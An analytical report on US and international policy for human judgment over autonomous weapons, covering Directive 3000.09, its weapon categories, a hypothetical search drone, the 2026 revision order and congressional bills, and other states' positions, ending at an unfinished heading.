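# Human control of autonomous weapons: what military rules require, what the military expects, and how the weapons are reviewed and tested

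## The human's place in a decision to attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by a human operator. Such weapons predate most of the public debate about them. US warships have carried such a gun since 1980, and Israel's Harpy, a drone that attacks enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. The software has changed more recently. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on the subject, contrasts older air defenses with machine-learning systems. The older defenses run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced a particular output. Machine-learning systems acquire their rules from training examples, and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in surroundings unlike those examples.

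How much a human must do in an attack by an autonomous weapon, and when, is mainly a matter of military policy. In the United States, the central text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but in early December there was still no sign of a new public text, so the January 2023 definitions remain the relevant ones.

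### The steps of an attack

An attack is a series of tasks rather than a single decision to fire, and a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense's joint doctrine for all the services, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses the same names. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the first four to a 1996 speech in which the Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". "Engage" and "assess" were added later.

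To find is to detect something that might be worth attacking. To fix is to identify it positively and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit. To track is to follow it with sensors, and if they lose it, the crew may have to identify it again. People decide whether to attack in the step confusingly called "target". Staff check the proposed attack against the law, the orders in force and a list of places that nobody may strike. They also estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This can be the slowest of the six steps. To engage is to confirm that the target is hostile, give the order and attack. To assess is to find out whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. The steps often overlap. For example, an armed drone that spots a vehicle with its own camera may complete the first two almost simultaneously.

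Machines already do some of the work of an attack in weapons that cause little controversy. With a homing missile, an operator selects a target such as a ship or a tank and fires, and the missile's seeker steers it the rest of the way. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on only after launch. The crew must aim and time the shot so that only the targets they chose are likely to be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

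The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun, is a warship's last defense against missiles that have got past everything else. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun can carry out every step of an attack on its own, from search and detection through evaluation, tracking and engagement to assessing the kill. Automation is not rare in air defense. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) records the automated and autonomous features of twenty-eight air-defense systems.

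The Patriot, an Army battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In both, its radar and computer detect and classify flying objects, and the crew add information from other sources. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the crew can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* that his main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence what the computer does.

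Loitering munitions are drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes several that differ widely in how much they leave to people. Human operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American model, and gave up control only for the final dive, although the drone could keep pursuing a selected target if the link failed. The Harpy detects and destroys radar emitters by itself. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly perceive, select and strike a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio control. Ukrainian intelligence, the source for the V2U's autonomy, is well placed to examine the wreckage but is not neutral.

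### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies these weapons by who selects the target. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The informal terms human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop make largely the same distinctions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the directive's categories.

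| Category | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation | Informal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Selects each target or specific target group | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, with no supervision | The weapon | None needed | Human out of the loop |

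The operator-supervised weapon in the middle row is a kind of autonomous weapon, since it will attack if the operator does nothing. In the top row, the human in the loop need not approve every shot. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a whole group that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. But "any tank of this model" is not a specific target group, so a commander who sends out a weapon against whatever tanks it finds is letting the weapon select the targets.

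The Congressional Research Service states explicitly that whether a weapon counts as autonomous does not depend on how sophisticated it is. The small quadcopters that Ukraine used in June 2025 against airfields deep inside Russia had computer vision, could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal, and could identify and prioritize targets. But operators chose the final target groups on their screens, which makes the quadcopters semi-autonomous, though only just. The Phalanx, which dates from the 1970s, is autonomous whenever its crew lets it fire by itself.

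Lundgren and Wood (2026) object in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a definition like this is too broad. It covers purely mechanical devices, even landmines, which the directive has to exclude by name. Read literally, it might also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts messages at them. This is a serious problem for someone drafting a ban, but the narrower definitions have a worse one. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The broad definition is more useful for examining who decides on an attack, because better software does not by itself move a weapon from one category to another.

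The way people use a weapon can change whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator makes the final decision on each target, so in practice the Altius is semi-autonomous. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

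### Who is responsible for what

The commander sets the aim of an operation and decides how much risk is acceptable and who may approve an attack. The operator runs the weapon. The operator normally has the authority to fire in strikes planned in advance, but may need clearance from a control post to attack a target that appears mid-mission.

Both work under rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom forces may fight in a particular operation. The U.S. Air Force explains that these rules may be stricter than the law of war but never looser.

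The law of war imposes three duties that bear directly on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or order an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. The Air Force illustrates proportionality with an armored vehicle parked at a school. The vehicle is a lawful target, but whether an attacker may strike it, and with which munition, depends on who is likely to be hurt.

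The directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Only a person, such as the one who launches a drone, can commit a war crime.

Everyone wants to avoid unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to civilians nearby. Whether an engagement is unintended depends on what the humans intended, so even a weapon that works perfectly can cause one if its users misjudged what it would do.

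### Why armed forces want less human involvement, and why others worry

The oldest reason for making weapons autonomous is speed. An incoming ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through the steps of a decision to attack, and Hawley recounts that this is why Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. An autonomous drone can also carry on after the enemy jams its radio link, when a drone that depends on that link is of little use. A third reason is that one person cannot steer dozens of drones at a time. Anduril advertises teams of cheap aircraft under a single human's command.

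The most obvious worry is that the weapon will hit the wrong target, and ARI warns that a targeting program trained in one region can give wrong answers with high confidence in another. The US government replied to such concerns in 2018 that automated identification and tracking can also make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. A second worry is that if the weapon selected the target, it may be unclear whether the commander who approved the mission is responsible for an unlawful attack. A third is that drones running the same software share its faults, so a mistake one gunner might make once can recur across a whole fleet before anyone notices.

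ARI observes that the same facts support the cases for and against autonomy. This seems right, at least for jamming, which can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. Losing that link is the best reason to let the weapon act alone, but it also means the operator can no longer stop it.

### The search drone

The search drone, a weapon invented here as an example, is an armed aircraft that patrols an area of 10 square kilometers for 30 minutes, looking for armored vehicles to attack. It carries a camera and a classifier, a program trained on labeled pictures to tell armored vehicles from everything else. The classifier scores each object in view, and the drone treats any object above a certain score as an armored vehicle. A radio link carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone, but hills or jamming may cut it.

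The drone finds, identifies and tracks vehicles by itself, and its category depends on the operator's role in the attack. It is semi-autonomous if it transmits a picture and waits for the operator to approve an attack on that vehicle. It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if it signals that it is about to attack and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. If it attacks with nobody supervising, the human is out of the loop. The aircraft, camera and classifier are the same in all three cases, and the only difference may be a software setting and an order.

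A supervised drone can change category in mid-flight if it loses its link, because nobody can then supervise it. Its designers must decide in advance what it does when that happens. It could fly home, keep searching without firing, or attack anything its classifier scores high enough. The last option is the most useful to a commander whose enemy jams all signals, but it also requires the most of the classifier.

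A very good classifier can help with distinction by telling a tank from a bus, but it cannot weigh the military value of destroying the tank against the harm to children in the school next to it. The commander has to deal with that beforehand, by choosing an area and an hour in which such a case is unlikely to arise. But people and vehicles keep moving through the area. If it is square, each side is a little over three kilometers long, and a car at 40 kilometers an hour crosses it in less than five minutes. Twenty minutes after launch, the people on the ground may be quite different from those the commander had in mind, and if the link is down, nobody can call the drone off.

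## What US policy requires: human judgment, not a human in the loop

The Department of Defense directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This standard is less specific than requiring a "human in the loop", a phrase the directive does not use. A weapon that selects its own targets can meet the standard, and at least in principle, having an operator approve every shot may not be enough.

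### Reading the central sentence

Under this sentence, weapons "will be designed to allow" this judgment, so the duty falls on the people who design and buy them. They comply if they give the operator a clear view of the target, enough time to think and a way to stop the attack, even if some operator later approves strikes without looking at the screen. Other parts of the directive cover how people behave. They require people to take care and obey the law of war, and they reprint the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. Under one of those principles, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". That comes closer to an order to use one's judgment, but it applies only to AI, and some autonomous weapons are decades older than the principles.

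The phrase "commanders and operators" leaves open who exercises judgment and when. For example, a commander might study the morning's reconnaissance, conclude that a valley holds an enemy armored company and nobody else, and send the search drone there for half an hour. The operator launches it and does nothing more. All the human judgment in the attack then comes from the commander, before the drone has found anything. The sentence permits this if that amount of judgment is "appropriate".

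US policy requires human judgment over "the use of force", which covers more than the weapon itself. The US government explained the difference in a paper on human-machine interaction that it submitted in August 2018 to the United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the paper, judgment over the use of force means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and take care to use it lawfully. They need not control it by hand. In the paper's example, an operator can control every function of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, because they reflexively press a button whenever the machine recommends a strike.

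This is a good point against the popular idea that it is enough for a person to approve each shot, but it does not show that judgment without control is enough. If refugees enter the valley after launch, the commander can reverse the decision to attack only if someone can call the drone back.

The 2018 paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every case. The right level can differ between weapons, between war at sea and war on land, between operations, and even between functions of the same weapon. For example, when missiles are approaching a ship on the open sea, the crew may reasonably let the Phalanx gun fire by itself, since they have only seconds and almost anything flying fast toward the ship is hostile. In a harbor next to a civilian airport, the same crew should keep much tighter control of the gun. In both places, the crew's most important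 judgment is the choice of mode, which they make before any target appears.

The idea behind all this is that a machine should help carry out what its commander intends. Automation can therefore sometimes increase a person's influence over the result. For example, a homing missile is more likely than an unguided one to hit the target the operator chose, even though the operator has less to do after firing.

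### The duties behind the phrase

A designer would have little idea what to build from the directive's central sentence alone, but the directive also sets several more concrete duties. These apply to both lethal and non-lethal weapons, but not to mines, cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Most importantly, testing and training must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and within any other constraints they set. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

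Suppose the enemy jams the search drone's satellite navigation, and the drone can no longer determine whether it is inside its 10 square kilometers. It may request instructions from its operator, but if jamming has also cut the radio link, it must stop attacking. Losing the link alone does not require it to stop. If the drone can still determine its location and has ten minutes left, it is within its limits and may go on selecting and attacking targets, provided that its commander intended it to do so unsupervised and the department has approved it for that use.

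The rule also does not cap the area or duration a commander can set. A commander might intend a drone to patrol a thousand square kilometers for two days, and a drone that stayed within those limits would comply with this duty. Any requirement that the plan itself be reasonable has to come from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the word "appropriate".

The Department of Defense sets more exact requirements for the controls. They must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and they must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. They must also report the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements matter because an operator who believes the search drone is waiting for approval when it is about to fire exercises no judgment over that attack.

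The department also wants technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. An engineer can record which pictures the drone's classifier was trained on and how often it was right on a test set, but explaining why it mistook a particular tractor for a tank is much harder.

The remaining requirements concern training. The armed services must certify that operators have learned enough about a weapon and its tactics to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. When most of the judgment takes place before launch, a commander who never operates the weapon may be the person who most needs to know what its classifier confuses with a tank.

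None of these duties requires perfection. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission. It states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, but it gives no figure for acceptable risk.

### One tank, a formation, or any tank of a given model

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on exactly what the operator has selected, and the search drone can be either.

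If the operator picks out one tank on the drone's video and orders an attack on it, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. This is true even if the drone steers itself, times its own shot and loses its link to the operator on the way.

Suppose instead that the operator marks a column of six tanks and orders the drone to attack it. The drone is still semi-autonomous, because the column is what the directive calls a "specific target group". The drone may choose which tank to attack first.

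If the order is instead to attack any tank of a given model inside the 10 square kilometers, the drone is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. The operator has described what to look for, and the drone determines which objects fit the description and attacks them.

Drawing the line here makes sense because a person has seen the specific objects in the column that the drone will attack, and could have noticed a bus among them. If the drone is instead ordered to attack any tank of that model, perhaps nobody has seen the target before the drone fires.

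The line is less clear when targets move. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance had found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, even within the area originally assigned, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones attack unlawfully.

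A sensible test, which the directive does not contain, would be whether the drones can tell those particular tanks from others. If a sensor has tracked each tank since the operator chose the formation, they are all still targets that a person selected. If the sensors lost them, the drones can only search for tanks that look similar, so the order is to attack any tank of a given model, even if it is officially described differently.

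A weapon's category mainly determines whether it needs extra approval from senior officials, not how much danger it poses to civilians. An order to attack any tank of one model might endanger nobody in an empty desert, while a strike on a single tank that an operator carefully selected could kill dozens of people in a market square. The standard of appropriate human judgment applies to both categories.

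### Classification by intention

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Under a literal reading, a drone that can select its own targets and can also engage targets selected by an operator fits both definitions.

The department classifies a weapon by the modes in which it intends people to use it. If one of these is autonomous, the weapon counts as autonomous for the purpose of the extra approval, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. A weapon that could select its own targets still counts as semi-autonomous if the department doesn't intend people to use it that way. Just Security notes that some weapons in service are capable of full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

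A test of capability alone would work badly. Many existing missiles that lock on after launch might count as autonomous weapons, since only the crew's aim and timing tie them to a chosen target. The test would also make no allowance for a force that owns a drone capable of acting alone but deliberately keeps a person in charge of each attack.

On the other hand, intentions can change much faster than hardware. A unit that keeps losing search drones to jamming has a strong motive to change the setting that makes them wait for approval. Changing it on the unit's own initiative would break the rules, because commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories. That requirement restrains a disciplined force, but it relies on obedience. It also doesn't help a foreign government predict what the drone will do, since inspecting the aircraft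 would not reveal the orders.

If the department never intended a weapon to select its own targets, testers had little reason to find out how well it does so. The autonomous mode that a unit switches on in an emergency may therefore be the least understood. Leaving that mode out of the software would prevent this, though armed forces may be reluctant to give up a function they could need later. Classifying weapons by their intended use seems workable for a military supervising itself, but it seems unlikely to reassure anyone else.

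### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The department issued the directive on November 21, 2012, and replaced it on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version to reporters, called it "not a major policy change". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he also said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, also said the new version revised the old policy without radically changing it.

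According to Breaking Defense, the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles, a flow chart for officials and a working group to advise them, but no major new limits on development. Its central sentence stayed almost the same, with "shall be designed" becoming "will be designed".

The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, described a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 definition has only "an operator". The text gives no support for the idea that this change lets a computer serve as the operator, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

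Other changes are more substantive. The 2012 text limited an attack's timeframe, and the 2023 text also limits its geographic area. The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it, and the 2023 text improves on this by stating explicitly that a model of tank does not qualify.

The 2012 text explicitly required designers to ensure that if an unmanned vehicle carrying semi-autonomous weapons lost communications, the weapons would not select and attack targets that no authorized operator had chosen. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence, though its definitions should lead to much the same result, since a drone intended to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and no longer qualifies as semi-autonomous. But designers must now work out the rule for a very common failure from the definitions, where they previously had a plain instruction.

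### Is "appropriate" too vague?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive's standard for human judgment is open to such criticism because the directive never defines "appropriate". An official who wants to approve a weapon can declare its level of human judgment appropriate, and critics have no agreed measure to prove otherwise. "Judgment" is also a weaker requirement than the "control" that many campaigners want.

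The United States says the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. A fixed rule would work badly. The Phalanx would be useless against incoming missiles if a person had to approve every shot, but a rule loose enough for the Phalanx would be far too loose for a drone hunting vehicles near a town.

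This is a convincing argument against a single rule for all weapons, but a much less convincing one against rules for particular kinds of weapon. The department could, for example, specify how recently someone must have looked at an area before a drone may hunt there unsupervised, or in which surroundings a supervised drone must keep its link. Just Security lists factors that should matter, including the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and how the weapon might fail. The 2023 text includes most of these, but does not specify how much judgment any combination of them requires.

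The standard does rule out some weapons. A drone with no limits on where it could fly, controls that its operators could not understand and no training for its commanders would clearly violate it. The standard is harder to apply to a weapon that has sensible limits and good controls but leaves every choice of target to a classifier. Two reasonable officials could disagree about whether that weapon meets it.

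### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered the update to the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set the 90-day deadline and called for a review every year after that, to keep pace with the capabilities of AI.

The memorandum could be used to argue for either a looser or a stricter text. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". It does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its definition of controllability could support a demand for supervision during an attack, or it could mean only fixing the software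 afterwards.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. He expressed concern that a hurried revision could speed up fielding, leave less room for testing, or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He requested answers by June 26 to six questions about friendly fire, manipulation by adversaries, harm to civilians in host countries, and whether allies know about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory.

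Gallego's most interesting argument is that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a weapon into causing such an incident. Even someone with no interest in the ethics of autonomous weapons should accept this as a reason for caution. However, none of the six questions is about what level of human judgment the new text would treat as appropriate.

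Others hoped that the rewrite would fix the definitions. Just Security proposed modest changes, asking the department to explain how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, including in cases such as the scattered tanks, and to clarify where the definitions place AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a more ambitious proposal. It would extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. The paper argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies and explodes, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs it. Such software can combine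 reports from many sensors, assign targets and choose when to attack.

Suppose a program at headquarters chooses a tank and sends its position to the search drone, which attacks that tank and nothing else. The drone would not be semi-autonomous under the present definitions, although someone might call it that because it selected nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks what an operator has selected, and an operator is a person. The definitions handle the program at headquarters less well, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and officials may not think of a program on a server as a weapon.

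CSIS has identified a real gap, but its remedy may be too broad. It would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include much planning software whose suggestions people still review. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Horowitz, now out of government, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, argue that programs that recommend targets to commanders are not weapon systems, because people then decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to those who operate the weapons. That distinction holds as long as someone really does decide, but the CSIS view is better once the software sends its choices straight to the drones.

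The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026, and the department had published no revision by early December. It may have made changes without publishing them. The White House also ordered a classified annex to its memorandum, and some of the new policy on military AI may never become public.

### Human judgment in the defense bill

A secretary of defense can change a directive without asking Congress, which is one reason several senators tried in 2026 to write the requirement for human judgment into law. Their bills followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over fully autonomous weapons.

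Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced *S. 4682* (2026) on June 4, the day before the president's order. Its stated purpose is to set requirements for human judgment when the department's autonomous weapons use force. On June 8, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which addresses design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Another Senate bill, S. 4656, defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words as the directive. The senators were mostly trying to give existing policy the force of law.

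The most promising route was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on June 10. The sections on autonomous weapons largely followed language from Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Kelly also secured a provision meant to ensure that humans retain authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

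The draft went further than the directive in one respect, because it would apply to how people use weapons as well as how the weapons are designed. It would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association quotes it. An operator who approved strikes without looking could therefore put the department in breach, however good the controls were. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force and would essentially ban AI from launching nuclear weapons.

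The same report describes a ban on applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Headlines about a ban on killer robots were misleading, because the search drone could still hunt any tank of a given model if its commander had exercised an appropriate level of judgment beforehand. The draft would make the standard harder for a future secretary to abandon, but it would also put the policy's vaguest word, "appropriate", into law.

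Opinion on the draft was still divided in October. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, criticized the Senate's version for containing dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation". Horowitz had presented the 2023 directive, so his preference for flexible policy over detailed statute is unsurprising. His objection still has some merit, because a law written around today's drones may suit the next generation poorly, and Congress is slower than the Pentagon to correct a mistake.

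The House passed its own version on July 22. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text, and its announcement did not mention autonomous weapons. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on operational autonomy for unmanned surface vessels in its titles on procurement and research. No section heading in those two titles mentions human judgment, but a rule on it could just as well be in the bill's more general provisions. It was therefore uncertain on December 8 whether the Senate's language had survived the negotiations, and the bill was not yet law.

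## What other armed forces and international talks require

The British, NATO and Australian standards closely resemble the American one, and none of them plainly forbids the search drone from attacking unsupervised. China and Russia endorse human control in general terms. Many other states want a treaty with firmer rules. The UN talks that might have started work on one ended on November 21, 2026, without deciding whether any new rules will be binding.

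### National standards

Britain describes its standard in more than one way. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, quotes the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for AI, Joint Service Publication 936, as requiring "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's broader 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which can be live supervision or limits that people set on the weapon in advance. The search drone's fixed area and flight time are such limits, so Britain could approve an unsupervised drone for a valley that is empty enough.

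British air doctrine from the same year, by contrast, states that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and "no intention of developing them" (quoted by Lundgren and Wood). This describes the government's plans but does not prohibit anything. Britain also still defines autonomy more narrowly than the United States, so the search drone might not count as autonomous there.

NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", almost the same words as the Pentagon's ethical principle for AI, and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The principles are a political commitment, and each ally still writes its own rules. They would allow the search drone if the people who sent it took appropriate care and someone was clearly responsible for the attack.

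Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to "values-based principles" and proportionate controls. The Cove's article, which is professional commentary and not doctrine, says Australia has published nothing that turns these into a standard for a commander approving a strike. In the article's hypothetical example, an officer has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94, and has to ask a legal adviser over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article reports that, in practice, Australians deployed with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. An Australian unit that borrowed American search drones would probably follow American rules.

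Russia told other governments in September 2026 that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law of war, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Russia as seeing no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state decides what form human control takes, the search drone is under human control whenever the Russian government judges that it is. Russia can therefore support human control in Geneva while using the V2U, which reportedly selects its own targets.

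China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Its position paper that year described weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn to exceed people's expectations. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the ban's criteria technologically and logically implausible. The search drone would escape the ban because it learns nothing in flight and its operator can recall it as long as the link works. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute, a research center at West Point, concludes that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

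Israel's best-known statement on the subject concerns Lavender, software its military used to help identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on Lavender's target lists and that personnel approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The military called the published figures baseless and said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Because Lavender recommends targets and does not attack them, this statement leaves open whether Israel would let a search drone fire unsupervised. But Israel has long had the autonomous Harpy, which suggests that it does not object in principle.

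| | Operative words | Whom they bind | Search drone with nobody supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight"; "context-appropriate human involvement" | The ministry and armed forces, as internal policy | Possible if limits set in advance suffice, though Britain has disclaimed plans for armed autonomous aircraft |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Allies, politically | Allowed if a responsible person took appropriate care |
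| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles, proportionate controls | Its defense organization, as internal policy | Unclear, with no published standard for commanders |
| Russia | Human control in forms that each state chooses | Nobody | Allowed |
| China | Human control in general terms | Nobody | Probably allowed |
| Israel | Systems that "aid human analysis" | Nobody | The statement does not cover it |

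The law of war still applies to all of these forces. The Cove's article describes the American, British and NATO standards as sharing this legal basis and differing mainly in procedures, training and record-keeping.

### What "meaningful human control" asks for

A British campaign group called Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into wide use in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out control by a person who presses a button without knowing what the weapon is about to hit. Governments have never agreed on a definition, and Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN group of experts on these weapons moved from the phrase to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

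In September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement to that group for 42 countries. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes them calling the group's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and saying they were ready to begin. In the quoted passages, the countries ask to negotiate on a text that already combined judgment with control, not for one particular definition. The Cove's article, however, presents them as advocates of meaningful human control. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

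The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has more specific demands. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

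The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object wherever it goes. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon reaches it. The ICRC also wants to keep the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

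The search drone does better under these proposals than one might expect because it targets vehicles rather than people. But "armored vehicle" is too broad a description of its targets because it includes armored ambulances, which the law protects and which can look much like troop carriers from the air. The drone would need a narrower list of targets and a classifier that could recognize a red cross on a muddy hull.

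In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States argues that the existing law of war does not require human control, and that a fixed requirement could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. The first point is largely correct, since the law regulates attacks and their effects and does not prescribe how a person must operate a weapon. But that point is a weak argument against a new treaty, because states negotiate treaties to add to existing law.

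### Would the two standards decide cases differently?

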